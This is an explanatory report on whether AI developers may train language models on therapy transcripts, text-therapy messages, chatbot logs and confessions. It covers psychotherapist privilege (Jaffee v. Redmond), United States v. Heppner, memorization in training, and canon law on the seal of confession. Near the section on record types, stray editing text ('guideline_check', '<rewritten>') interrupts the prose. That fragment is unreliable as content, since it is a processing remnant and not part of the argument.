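# Confidential Counseling Conversations as Training Data for Language Models

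## Counseling records and how a language model learns from them

People tell therapists, crisis counselors and clergy about affairs, addictions and thoughts of suicide, usually on the understanding that the listener will keep it private. For most of the history of these professions, little remained of a conversation except what the listener remembered or wrote down. Many such conversations are now saved in full as transcripts or message logs. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text and could be trained on these records. Whether developers may ethically do this, and on what terms, depends on what counselors promise and what the law permits. It also depends on what happens to a sentence once a model has trained on it, a technical question that most of those promises and laws predate.

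### Privacy, confidentiality and privilege

Suppose a married woman tells her therapist that she is having an affair. Privacy is her interest in deciding who learns of it and what they do with the knowledge. Confidentiality is the therapist's duty not to reveal it, so the therapist may not repeat it to her husband, or to a colleague over lunch. Privilege is a rule of evidence that generally lets her stop a court from forcing the therapist to disclose it, even if her husband files for divorce and his lawyer subpoenas the therapist's testimony or documents. A friend who heard the same story could repeat it and would have to answer the subpoena.

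The National Crime Victim Law Institute, in *Protecting Victims' Privacy* (2017), compares privacy to a closet in the client's home, confidentiality to a locked safe inside the closet, and privilege to a lockbox inside the safe. The therapist has a key to the safe and has promised not to open it for anyone else, but a judge can order the therapist to hand over that key if the judge decides that other interests outweigh the client's. Only the client has the key to the lockbox, and opening it is one form of waiver, the loss of a privilege. Some privileges are "qualified", which means a court can order disclosure once the side seeking the material has shown enough need for it. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court recognized a psychotherapy privilege in the federal courts, reasoning that the mere possibility of disclosure could interfere with treatment.

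Confidentiality only partly covers the reuse of counseling records. Suppose the therapist keeps a transcript of the session on a software company's server, and the company trains a model on it. Nobody has told the husband about the affair, and no court has compelled anyone to speak. Still, the woman talked about it to get help with her marriage, and the company has used her words for another purpose, which privacy lawyers call secondary use. Confidentiality is relevant to the therapist's decision to let an outsider hold the transcript. Any rule that stops the company from training on it, or stops the therapist from licensing it to a developer, has to come mainly from privacy law, contract, or the limits of what the woman agreed to.

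### Kinds of record

How much a model could learn about her depends on which record exists.

| Record | Who produces it | What it would hold of the affair |
|---|---|---|
| Progress note | The therapist, for the medical record | Perhaps "marital conflict", beside the diagnosis and treatment plan |
| Psychotherapy notes | The therapist, in a separate file | The therapist's own thoughts about what she said |
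| Verbatim transcript | A human transcriber or an AI note-taker | Every sentence either of them spoke |
| Text-therapy messages | Client and therapist, as they type | The whole exchange |
| Crisis-line chat | A person in distress and a crisis counselor | The whole exchange, possibly without a name |
| Pastoral notes | A member of the clergy | Whatever the minister chose to write, possibly nothing |
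| Chatbot log | A user and a language model | The whole exchange, with no human counselor who owes her confidentiality |

HIPAA, the US law that governs health information held by most health providers, insurers and their contractors, gives a therapist's psychotherapy notes more protection than it gives progress notes. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines psychotherapy notes as notes in which a mental health professional documents or analyzes a counseling conversation and which are kept separate from the rest of the patient's record. According to Health.mil's *Info Paper Psychotherapy Notes* (2021), the category excludes session times, the type and frequency of treatment, test results, and any summary of diagnosis, symptoms, plan or progress. A progress note contains roughly those items and can be a few sentences long.

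"-external notes, not in the prose.
- The last sentence gives a fact rather than a punchy line.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
A word-for-word transcript preserves much more of what a client said than a counselor's notes do. In *Jaffee*, the family of a man shot and killed by a police officer sought her social worker's notes from about 50 counseling sessions she had after the shooting. The therapy transcripts studied in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) averaged 151 turns of speech per session. Fifty sessions of that length would contain about 7,500 turns, about half of them in the client's own words.

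Two changes in practice now routinely produce such records. The first is text therapy, on platforms such as Talkspace, where client and therapist write to each other and their messages form a transcript without anyone deciding to record the session. The second is AI note-taking software for spoken sessions. NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* describes how this software records and transcribes the session, then drafts a clinical note that the therapist can edit, save or discard. The process creates a full transcript even if the finished note is no longer than before. The co-chief executive of Berries, one of these products, says that it deletes the audio immediately and stores the transcripts, and that the company does not train its models on them.

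These tools appeal to therapists partly because they save time. One therapist, who also consults for Berries, told NPR that a note that used to take her 15 to 20 minutes now takes about two. SimplePractice and other companies sell the tools, generally for $19 to $99 a month. Clients may barely notice the change. Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas, asked for time to research the tool her therapist wanted to try. Halfway through the same session, she saw that the therapist had stopped taking notes in the usual way and had propped up an iPad, and she realized it was recording.

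### What training does with text

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training sets the weights. For the sentence "I have been seeing someone from work," the training program feeds in everything up to and including "from", finds the probability *p* that the model gives to "work", and computes an error, −ln *p*. If *p* is 1 percent, the error is about 4.6; if *p* is 50 percent, it is about 0.7. The program then changes the weights very slightly to lower the error, and repeats this across the rest of the text. This makes "work" a little more likely to follow those words, and enough repetition can make it very likely, even though the sentence is not saved in the model as it would be in a file.

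Developers train a language model in stages. They begin by collecting and filtering an immense amount of text from across the internet (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, teaches the model general patterns of language from that text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pretraining text alone takes up 22.4 terabytes for OLMo 2, a model whose makers published its training data. A counseling transcript could enter at this stage if someone had posted it online, or if a developer added a private archive that contained it.

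Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialized dataset, which for OLMo 2 contained 939,000 examples. To build a counseling model, a developer might pair each therapist's turn with the conversation before it and train the model to produce that turn. Records from a few clients can supply many examples. Chen and colleagues studied a collection of 243,407 turns from conversations with 37 clients, though they did not train a model on it. If half of those turns are the therapists', the collection could supply roughly 120,000 examples.

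Fine-tuning can leave a model's original weights unchanged. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models*, Xue, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a counseling model using LoRA, a common shortcut that freezes each original grid of weights *W* and learns a small correction to it. The model then runs on *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin grids. If *W* measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together hold 65,536 for a correction of rank 8. What the model learned from the sessions is stored in the correction, so deleting the correction restores the original model, as long as the developer has kept it separate.

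Preference training comes later. Each example is a message with two possible replies, one marked as better, and the program adjusts the weights to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse. OLMo 2 was trained on 378,000 such examples. For a counseling model, a clinician could mark the better replies, or the developer could use thumbs-up clicks from users. OLMo 2's last stage, with 29,900 examples, was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the program reinforces those that score well.

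In these later stages the client's words would mostly serve as the prompt, the text the model responds to, but the model may still memorize them. Barbero and colleagues found that the open models they tested repeated prompts from both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They counted close matches in meaning as well as exact copies, and their method relies on a kind of access that users of closed commercial models do not normally have. However, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) treats it as well established that some leading commercial models memorize enormous amounts of copyrighted text.

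### Improving a product without training the model

A company can learn a great deal from counseling sessions without changing a model's weights, for example by using them for evaluation. A developer can give a model the client's side of a past session and ask clinicians to judge its replies, or have the model rate the session itself. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate anonymized transcripts for the therapist's empathy, the client's self-disclosure and several other qualities. The ratings agreed well with those of trained human annotators (0.60 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

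Chen and colleagues also rewrote the model's instructions. A language model in a product follows standing instructions in plain language, which developers can edit to change its behavior. The researchers tried different wordings, checked each against human ratings, and found that scores became more consistent when the instructions required the model to cite specific cues from the conversation. A company with a counseling chatbot could read its logs and revise the instructions in the same way, for instance by telling the model to ask a question before giving advice. Revising the instructions puts a client's words in the product only if someone includes a real exchange as an example, and even then the words are not in the model's weights.

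The third method is look-up. If a therapist asks when a client first mentioned an affair, the software searches the stored records and copies the relevant passage into the model's input, and the model answers from it. The model's weights don't change. The danger is that the software might show a stored passage to the wrong person. Deleting a record from the store and any backups removes it.

Pretraining, fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning can all leave a client's words inside a model. Evaluation, rewritten instructions and look-up cannot do so by themselves, but they can lead to it if someone later trains on their output, or if the outside company that runs the model keeps the text and trains on it. Chen and colleagues address that last possibility by stating that their provider does not train on submitted data, so the protection depends on the provider's terms. The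 difference between training and other uses also matters when reading company promises. A firm that pledges never to train on sessions may still read, score and search them, and a firm that asks permission to "improve our services" may intend to train on them.

### Why developers want real sessions, and why few are public

Developers who cannot get real sessions often have a language model write imaginary ones. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, compared such dialogues with real chats between people seeking help and trained peer supporters. Clients often felt better by the end in both, but the counselor's emotion was more weakly linked to how the client felt next in the synthetic dialogues. Gong and colleagues measured this link as conditional mutual information, *I*(*X*ₜ; *Y*ₜ₊₁ | *Y*ₜ), which is how much the counselor's emotion (*X*) helps predict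 the client's next level of distress (*Y*) beyond what the client's current distress predicts. After they adjusted for the stage of the conversation, it was 0.019 bits in the real chats and 0.001 in a set of 100 synthetic ones. Explicit instructions to make the two speakers respond to each other raised the synthetic figure only to 0.002.

These numbers are small even for the real chats, but all eight synthetic sets examined fell significantly short of them on this measure. A model trained on such dialogues could plausibly learn when clients tend to improve without learning which replies help them.

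Part of the contrast may arise because peer support is not therapy. The peer supporters talked about themselves in 11.9 percent of their turns, while counselors in the synthetic sets did so in at most 2.5 percent. In a Chinese collection that preserves the turns of real counselors, the figure was 1.2 percent, so the synthetic counselors may be closer to professionals in this respect than they appear when compared with peer supporters. *Feel the Difference?* (2025) provides better evidence about therapy because it compared real and model-written sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy. Emotion varied more in the real sessions, but clients in both recovered from emotional swings at largely similar rates.

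Public collections of real sessions remain rare. Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems*, found 89 datasets of real clinical mental health data, many of them brain scans or diagnostic interviews. Most of the 89 are private, and only one, a restricted set of counseling recordings, was suited to training a model to respond as a therapist would. They attribute the scarcity to privacy law in the United States and Europe, the risk that readers could identify people even in anonymized text, and the difficulty of getting explicit consent from people who reasonably fear misuse. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) also cites restrictions from research ethics boards.

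Collecting and labeling sessions is also expensive because it takes a long time and requires professionals, as *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026) notes. Privacy research faces the same shortage. According to *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), researchers have proposed synthetic data for cases in which confidentiality makes real data unavailable. But companies that host text therapy or transcribe sessions accumulate word-for-word counseling conversations in the ordinary course of business, so they hold the material that outside researchers find hardest to obtain.

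## What therapist privilege protects and what it leaves open

### Jaffee v. Redmond

*Jaffee* arose from a police shooting in June 1991. Mary Lu Redmond, an officer in Hoffman Estates, Illinois, answered a call about a fight at an apartment complex and shot and killed Ricky Allen, who she believed was about to stab a man he was chasing. Allen's relatives testified that he was unarmed when he came out of the building. His estate sued Redmond for excessive force, and its lawyers wanted her social worker Karen Beyer's notes to use in cross-examining her.

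The trial judge ordered disclosure of the notes, and both women refused. The judge then told the jurors that the refusal had no legal justification and that they could presume the notes would have hurt Redmond's case. The jury awarded the estate $545,000. An appeals court overturned the verdict, and in 1996 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision by seven votes to two.

The holding protects confidential communications between a licensed psychotherapist and a patient "in the course of diagnosis or treatment" from "compelled disclosure". Psychiatrists, psychologists and licensed social workers count as psychotherapists. The wording does not cover conversations with unlicensed crisis-line volunteers or peer supporters, however private, though a state may have a broader rule. Clergy have a separate privilege.

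Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, reasoned that a physician can often treat a physical ailment on the basis of an examination and tests, but a therapist depends on what the patient is willing to say. A patient who fears exposure will say less, and treatment will suffer. Stevens added that courts would gain little by forcing disclosure, because without a privilege, patients would avoid making the damaging admissions that an opponent hopes to find.

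The appeals court had also recognized a privilege, but it allowed a judge to set it aside if the need for the evidence outweighed the patient's interest in privacy. The Supreme Court rejected that balancing because it would happen long after the session, and patients need to be able to predict whether a conversation will stay private when they are deciding what to say. Stevens quoted an earlier decision, which said that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all".

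Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in dissent that the majority had described the benefit of the privilege but not its harm, which was "occasional injustice" to people who could not prove a valid claim or defense without the evidence. He noted that people have always taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, and that no privilege covers what a child tells a mother. He asked how psychotherapy had become a thriving practice before the privilege existed if patients would not speak freely without one. He also saw no reason why an officer who admitted to her therapist that she had fired her gun without cause should be able to deny it in court.

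Much of this disagreement depends on how many patients have lawsuits in mind when they talk to a therapist, which neither side established. For the general claim that therapy needs confidentiality, Stevens relied on studies cited in briefs from the psychiatrists' and psychologists' associations. On litigation, he wrote that patients would hold back particularly when it was obvious that the events behind their treatment would probably lead to a lawsuit. That description fits patients in therapy because of a police shooting or a divorce much better than patients with ordinary depression.

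### Who holds the privilege and how a patient loses it

The privilege belongs to the patient. The statute text published by the Florida Senate allows the patient, the patient's lawyer, or a guardian to claim it, or a personal representative after the patient's death. The psychotherapist may also claim it, but only on the patient's behalf. The statute does not list a company that stores the messages among those who may claim it.

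The version of the privilege that applies depends on the lawsuit. If the married woman's husband files for divorce in a state court, that state's law governs. Federal courts apply the *Jaffee* privilege to claims under federal law. According to Judge Michael Simon in *Swan v. Miss Beau Monde, Inc.*, most also apply it when a case combines federal and state claims.

The Supreme Court left most exceptions to later cases. It did expect the privilege to give way if a therapist could avert a serious threat of harm to the patient or others only by disclosing what the patient had said. State legislatures had already written many exceptions. Florida's privilege does not apply to communications relevant to proceedings to compel a patient's hospitalization. Scalia found that most states with a privilege for social workers excluded information about child abuse, and that Illinois and Wisconsin excluded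 confidences about homicide.

Patients can also lose the privilege by suing. A person who asks for money for emotional distress has made her state of mind part of the case, and the other side will want to know what she told her therapist. Federal courts disagree about when this amounts to waiver, and Simon sorts their decisions into three approaches:

- Broad: she waives the privilege merely by asking for emotional-distress damages.
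- Middle: she keeps it if she claims only "garden variety" distress, but loses it if she alleges a specific psychiatric injury or unusually severe distress.
- Narrow: she loses it only if she plans to call a therapist as an expert witness and put the privileged conversations at issue, or otherwise uses the privilege unfairly, for example by revealing the helpful parts of her therapy and withholding the rest.

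Simon chose the narrow approach in a suit by Je'Leah Swan, a cosmetology student who alleged sexual harassment and discrimination. She said her school's treatment had caused her anxiety and depression, and the school asked for her counseling records. Under the broad approach, her request for damages would have been enough to waive the privilege.

Other cases differ on whether a plaintiff's claim waives the privilege. Presnell on Privileges' *Spouse Asserts Emotional-Distress Claim, Waives Privilege over Marriage Counseling Records* (2021) describes a case in which the claim exposed records of a couple's counseling. A plaintiff in a case published by the New York State Courts acknowledged that she had waived her privilege by putting her mental condition in issue. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, by contrast, was not convinced that a plaintiff had done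 so, and found no waiver. A patient starting therapy can hardly predict which approach a future judge will take, even though the Supreme Court gave predictability as its reason for refusing to balance.

### The Kamrass case

Jennifer Kamrass, a nurse practitioner, lost her job at the hospital company AdventHealth in 2021, when she was nearly nine months pregnant. She began writing to a psychologist about her marriage, finances and self-esteem on Talkspace, which AdventHealth provided as a benefit. In the following months she filed a pregnancy discrimination claim. Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace Therapy App Sessions Exposed in Court* reports that AdventHealth's lawyers subpoenaed her Talkspace records, including the messages, and used them against her. A federal judge ruled for AdventHealth, which said it had closed the facility for financial reasons.

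The most likely legal ground is waiver, though Proof News reports a subpoena and no ruling on privilege. The therapist had agreed to testify for Kamrass, and the reporter Annie Gilbertson told Hepburn, in *What's Happening With All Your Therapy App Messages?*, that the therapist entered the case as an expert witness. If her testimony put the conversations at issue, Kamrass would have lost the privilege even under the narrow approach.

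Talkspace's chief legal officer, John Reilly, told Proof News that the company did not produce the transcripts and that only Kamrass could have disclosed them at the time. This may well be true, but it would not have helped her. Gilbertson compared the transcripts to credit card records, which a lawyer can subpoena from the cardholder instead of the bank because the cardholder can log in and download them. Even if a platform refuses every subpoena, its users may still have a complete record that a court can make them hand over.

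Patients could waive the privilege in this way long before text therapy existed, but a waiver now exposes more because platforms keep whole transcripts. The lawyers questioned Kamrass's therapist for a whole day, and she said she was shocked by how much information they had.

### Why privilege does not stop training

Invoking her privilege does not help the married woman if a text-therapy platform trains a model on her messages. *Jaffee* gives her a right to resist compelled disclosure, but the company already had the messages and nobody has offered them as evidence, so a judge has no subpoena to quash and no testimony to exclude. *Jaffee* gives her no claim against a company that uses the messages for another purpose.

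Some state statutes combine privilege with a duty of confidentiality. An Oklahoma law that Scalia quoted in his dissent bars licensed social workers from disclosing what clients say and protects them from being compelled to disclose it. Such a law could stop a social worker from giving transcripts to an AI developer. But because it applies to social workers, it would not obviously cover a software company that receives messages directly from clients.

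The reasoning in *Jaffee* extends further than the rule. If patients hold back because a court might one day read their words, some may also hold back because a company will train on them. A subpoena gives the patient's words to an opponent who knows her name, while training may not show them to any human being. But few patients will ever face a subpoena, whereas a platform can train on all of its users' messages. A legislature persuaded by Stevens's argument could use it to justify limits on training, but a judge could not impose those limits by applying the privilege as it stands.

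### United States v. Heppner

Training could still affect the privilege indirectly. Only confidential communications are privileged, so a lawyer might argue that a patient who let a company train on her sessions never kept them confidential. A court accepted a similar argument in a fraud case unrelated to therapy.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, was the target of a federal investigation and already had lawyers when he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports on what he might argue in his defense. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, but he later shared the reports with them. A grand jury indicted him in October 2025 on charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers said the documents were privileged.

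Judge Jed Rakoff disagreed in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). Attorney-client privilege requires that a communication be between a client and an attorney, be confidential, and be made to obtain or provide legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of these requirements and perhaps all three.

Claude is not an attorney, and Rakoff wrote that this alone defeated the claim. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them to train Claude, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, so Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The purpose of the exchanges was a closer question, because Heppner said he had meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. Rakoff held that the relevant question was whether Heppner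 had sought legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. If his lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, as an expert working for them can.

Heppner also invoked the work product doctrine, which protects materials prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected that claim too, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he wrote them.

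A footnote in the opinion may matter more to therapy patients than the main holding. Heppner's lawyers had suggested that some of what he typed came from his privileged conversations with them. Rakoff wrote that even if it did, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing the information with Claude and Anthropic, just as he would have by telling any other third party. By the same logic, a patient who pastes her therapist's messages into a consumer chatbot could lose her privilege over them.

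### Criticism of the ruling

In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) accept the result but object to the reasoning about confidentiality. They argue that Rakoff had no need to consider the privacy policy once he had found that Claude was not a lawyer. Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and many legal software products have similar terms, so the same reasoning could remove protection from almost anything a client writes or stores online. They also find the opinion inconsistent, because Rakoff treats Claude as a tool when deciding whether it could be a lawyer and as a third party when deciding whether Heppner had revealed a secret.

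Curl and Kshirsagar point out that courts already have a way to handle privileged material held by outside companies. A law firm can store privileged files with a cloud company without waiving the privilege, as long as the service supports the firm's legal work and the company takes reasonable steps to keep the files confidential. The American Bar Association gives lawyers similar guidance, which it has extended to generative AI. Curl and Kshirsagar would ask what the client did and why, including whether she took reasonable steps to protect the material, and would give little weight to terms that few users read.

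They also cite two decisions in which courts put a person's expectations ahead of a company's policy. In one, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employee had not waived privilege by opening personal email on a work computer, despite the employer's policy on monitoring internet traffic. In the other, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that Google's terms of service did not extinguish a man's reasonable expectation of privacy from the government in his emails. The New Jersey case is more relevant because it concerned privilege, which has a different test from privacy against the government.

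The comparison with cloud storage is weakest on training, because a company that only stores a file does not use its contents to improve a product. Curl and Kshirsagar acknowledge this difference and consider it an open question whether a model's memorizing a document during training counts as disclosure for privilege purposes. The court in *Heppner* did not need to answer this question, because the policy also allowed Anthropic to give the data to outsiders directly.

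In February 2026, the month of Rakoff's ruling, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled that a person's exchanges with ChatGPT were protected work product. According to Curl and Kshirsagar, that person was self-represented. Heppner had lawyers but was not working at their direction, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Michigan ruling would not help most therapy patients, since the work product doctrine covers only materials prepared for litigation.

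### What Heppner means for therapy

Heppner lost his privilege claim mainly because he was talking to software. Someone who uses a chatbot in place of a therapist has the same problem under *Jaffee*, because no licensed professional is involved. A company's promise not to train on the chats would not create a privilege.

In text therapy with a human professional, the therapist is licensed and the purpose is treatment, so only confidentiality would be in dispute. Proof News reports that Talkspace, for instance, discloses in its privacy policy that it uses communications to "develop new products". An opposing lawyer could cite *Heppner* and argue that anyone who accepted those terms gave up confidentiality.

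There are good replies to that argument. The patient was writing to her therapist and the company carried the message, whereas Heppner was writing to Anthropic's own product. Rakoff relied on Anthropic's right to disclose data to third parties as well as its right to train, so his opinion does not establish that permission to train alone would be enough. Other federal trial judges do not have to follow him. The reasoning in *Jaffee* also counts against making the privilege depend on a privacy policy. If the privilege depended on one, a company could weaken it by revising a document that most users never read, and patients would lose the predictability that the Supreme Court wanted them to have.

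The argument could still succeed. Simon notes that in the federal courts of the western states, a person who asserts a privilege must prove both that it applies and that she has not waived it. A patient in a lawsuit there might have to explain why she considered her messages confidential after agreeing to let a company use them for purposes other than her treatment.

The patient's position is stronger if the company works only for the therapist. Florida's statute extends the privilege to people who take part in diagnosis or treatment under the psychotherapist's direction. An AI note-taker that transcribes a session, drafts the note and is not allowed to use the recording for anything else resembles an assistant who types up a therapist's dictation. A court might still question whether that work counts as taking part in treatment. HIPAA generally requires a contract that restricts what such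 a company does with patient information, and the contract is further evidence that the therapist meant to keep the session confidential.

If the same company also trains its own models on the transcript, it is no longer acting only as the therapist's assistant, and a court might treat it as an outsider, at least for that use. But the patient may never have seen the terms the therapist accepted. The privilege belongs to her, and a therapist in Florida may claim it only on her behalf, so it would be odd if the therapist could waive it by accepting a software contract. A careful therapist would avoid the issue by choosing a company whose contract prohibits training.

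### Chatbot logs and the proposed AI privilege

Without a privilege, chatbot conversations can become evidence even in lawsuits unrelated to the people who wrote them. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the parties disputed whether the company had to produce ChatGPT users' logs. An order of January 5, 2026, which Rakoff quoted in *Heppner*, found that users did not have substantial privacy interests in conversations that they had "voluntarily disclosed" to OpenAI and that it kept in the normal course of business. That wording makes no exception for requests for help with a failing marriage. A patient's messages to a licensed therapist have much better protection, because *Jaffee* does not let a court weigh the patient's privacy against the other side's need for evidence.

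Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called on lawmakers to create a legal privilege for conversations with AI. Part of *Jaffee* supports the idea. The Supreme Court extended the privilege to social workers partly because their clients are often poor people who could not afford a psychiatrist or psychologist, and it saw no public purpose in protecting only the more expensive counseling. Curl and Kshirsagar similarly point out that legal clients who can pay a human interpreter or accountant to help them work with their lawyers keep their privilege, while those who use an AI tool for the same job may lose it. A person who confides in a chatbot because she cannot afford therapy may likewise lack the privilege that a therapist's patient has.

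The legal scholar Ira Robbins opposes the proposal in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025). In a passage that Rakoff quoted, he argues that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", for example with a licensed professional who owes the client legal duties and can face discipline for breaking them. Chatbots are not licensed. The history in *Jaffee* gives this argument some support. In 1972, when only 12 states regulated social workers, a committee that proposed privileges for the federal courts left them out. The Supreme Court declined to follow the committee in 1996, partly because all 50 states regulated social workers by then. On that reasoning, AI counseling would need something comparable to licensing before it had a strong claim to a privilege.

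One of Stevens's arguments for the privilege is also harder to make for chatbots. He expected that without it, patients would not say the things an opponent in court might want to use. People already tell chatbots a great deal without a privilege, much as Scalia said patients had once done with therapists. Many of them may not know that a court can obtain their chats, and might say less if they did. But that would be a reason to warn them, not necessarily to withhold the evidence from courts.

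A privilege modeled on *Jaffee* would also leave the company free to train on users' conversations. A husband's lawyer could not obtain his wife's chats about her affair, but the company could still use them to improve its products. Lawmakers could instead grant the privilege only for services that agree not to train on conversations or share them. This would remove Rakoff's objection about confidentiality, though Robbins could still object that the user was not talking to an accountable human.

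## Confession and pastoral counseling

Privilege limits what a court can make a therapist reveal. The Catholic Church's rules on confession also limit how a priest may use what he hears, so they are more directly relevant to training language models. The rules are in the Code of Canon Law, the Church's legal code, which applies to Catholics and has no force of its own in a civil court.

### The seal of confession

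In sacramental confession, a Catholic tells a priest her sins and asks for absolution, the forgiveness that the Church teaches God grants through the priest. Canon 983 (reproduced by IntraText) calls the seal of confession "inviolable" and forbids the priest to betray the penitent in words or in any other way, for any reason. An interpreter and anyone else who learns of the sins from the confession must also keep them secret.

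Canon 984 forbids a priest to use what he learns in confession to the penitent's detriment, "even when any danger of revelation is excluded". If the parish bookkeeper confesses to stealing from the collection, the priest may not fire her for it, even if he gives another reason and no one guesses the real one.

The Apostolic Penitentiary (2019), a Vatican tribunal for matters of conscience, wrote that the secrecy of confession covers every sin the penitent mentions, including other people's sins and sins that are already public, even if the priest refuses absolution. It reasoned that the priest hears a confession in God's name, so as a man he does not know what was in it and could swear to that in good conscience. He must not deliberately recall a confession, and he must suppress any memory of it that returns.

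Under Canon 1386 in the Vatican's *New Book VI of the Code of Canon Law* (2021), a priest who directly breaks the seal of confession incurs automatic excommunication, which only the Holy See can lift. Canon lawyers call a violation direct if it reveals both the sin and the sinner, and indirect if it gives other people enough information to work them out. The punishment for an indirect violation depends on its gravity. *Sacramentorum Sanctitatis Tutela*, the Church's rules on the gravest offenses, reserves both kinds of violation for judgment in Rome.

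### Recording and anonymizing a confession

Church law already forbids making the confession transcripts that a developer would need. In 1988 the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican's doctrinal office, decreed automatic excommunication for anyone who used a technical device to record what a priest or penitent said in confession, or who spread it through the media. The 2021 revision of canon law added the offense to canon 1386. The punishment depends on the gravity of the offense and, for a priest, can include loss of clerical status. The ban covers simulated confessions as well as real ones, so a Catholic developer could not avoid it by sending actors to confess invented sins.

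An AI note-taker in the confessional would clearly fall under this ban if it saved audio. A company might argue that live transcription without saved audio is not a recording, since canon law requires penalties to be interpreted narrowly. The priest who switched it on would still be answerable under canon 983, because he would be passing the penitent's words to outsiders. A translation app on the penitent's phone is a harder case because it serves as an interpreter, which the canons allow, but may also send the confession to a company's server.

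If a confession were recorded anyway, removing every detail that could identify the penitent would deal with the danger of revelation. It would not settle whether anyone may use the transcript, because Canon 984 applies even without that danger. The remaining question would be whether the use harms the penitent.

The Penitentiary quotes Pope Francis as saying that the penitent must be certain "at any time" that the conversation will stay secret, and church authorities would very probably reject training on confessions for that reason. The wording of canon 984 alone leaves room for harmless uses of what a priest learns in confession, and priests presumably become better confessors by hearing confessions. A developer could argue that training is also harmless if nobody can trace the text to the penitent and she never learns of it. But a priest learns without a transcript, and the Penitentiary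 expects him to put particular confessions out of his mind.

### Whether a penitent can consent

A penitent who wanted to donate her confession could not authorize the priest to hand it over. According to the Apostolic Penitentiary, she cannot release him from secrecy once the sacrament is over, because the duty comes directly from God. Her permission only lets the priest discuss the confession with her later, outside the sacrament.

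Catholic theology has not always been this strict. The Supplement to Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae* holds that a penitent can permit a priest to tell someone else what she confessed. Her permission lets him know as a man what he had known only in God's place, so repeating it does not break the seal. The Penitentiary cites the same part of the Supplement for the distinction between these two kinds of knowledge, but concludes that a penitent cannot give such permission.

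In the Apostolic Penitentiary's view, a penitent's signed release for AI training would not permit the priest to disclose her confession. She remains free to talk about her own life, so she could write down everything she confessed and give it to a developer, but she may not record the confession itself. The developer would therefore have no reliable record of the priest's questions and advice, which are the part a counseling model would learn to produce.

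This rule also protects people from pressure to consent, since nobody gains by pressing a penitent for a release that has no effect. In therapy, by contrast, Jennifer Kamrass's messages became evidence after she brought a lawsuit, and an employer or a software company can make consent a condition of something a client needs. But the rule also overrides adults who understand the risks and want to help. Catholics can accept that on theological grounds. Anyone proposing a similar rule for therapy would need a different reason, such as the effect on other clients if releases became routine.

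### Confidentiality in other traditions

The Episcopal Church has a similar rule about disclosure. Its 1979 *Book of Common Prayer* calls the secrecy of a confession "morally absolute" for the confessor, who may not break it under any circumstances. The instruction has no counterpart to canon 984, so it leaves open whether and how a confessor may use the knowledge without disclosing it.

Bishops of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, who lead local congregations, also hear confessions. In the Arizona Supreme Court case *Doe v. The Corporation* (2026), the church explained that bishops have a "solemn duty" to keep what members tell them confidential. But they may share it with other authorized church leaders, and a disciplinary council may hear it too. Since the events in that case, the church has added a handbook provision requiring disclosure when it is necessary to prevent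 serious injury.

For training data, the Catholic and Latter-day Saint approaches differ most in whether a record of a confession can exist at all. A Catholic priest can never brief his successor about a member's confession, but a Latter-day Saint bishop can, and written notes would be a natural way to do it. That permission covers only church leaders, so it gives the bishop no basis for sending the notes to a software company.

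### The Arizona rulings

Under civil law, the clergy-penitent privilege keeps some confidential conversations with clergy out of legal proceedings. Two unanimous Arizona Supreme Court rulings in the summer of 2026 show how much this protection depends on who holds the privilege and what counts as a confession.

*Doe* concerned Paul Adams, who told his bishop around 2011 that he had sexually abused one of his children. He repeated the admission in front of his wife and later before a disciplinary council, which excommunicated him. Neither that bishop nor his successor reported him. Federal investigators found a video of the abuse online in 2017, and three of Adams's children later sued the church and the bishops.

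Arizona requires anyone who reasonably believes that a child is a victim of abuse to report it. But a clergy member who learns of abuse through a confession or confidential communication may stay silent if he determines that silence is "reasonable and necessary" within the concepts of his religion. The court ruled for the church on July 30. It held that the First Amendment generally bars judges and juries from deciding whether a clergy member applied his own religion's doctrine correctly, unless there was fraud or collusion for secular purposes.

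The court also distinguished two privileges that a lower court had treated as one. In an ordinary civil case, the person who confessed holds the privilege, and her pastor may not testify about the confession without her consent. In litigation over child abuse, she loses that privilege, and the clergy member has his own. His privilege, the court wrote, "does not protect the penitent's privacy rights". It exists to keep the state from forcing him to violate his religious duties, so he could choose to testify and she could not stop him.

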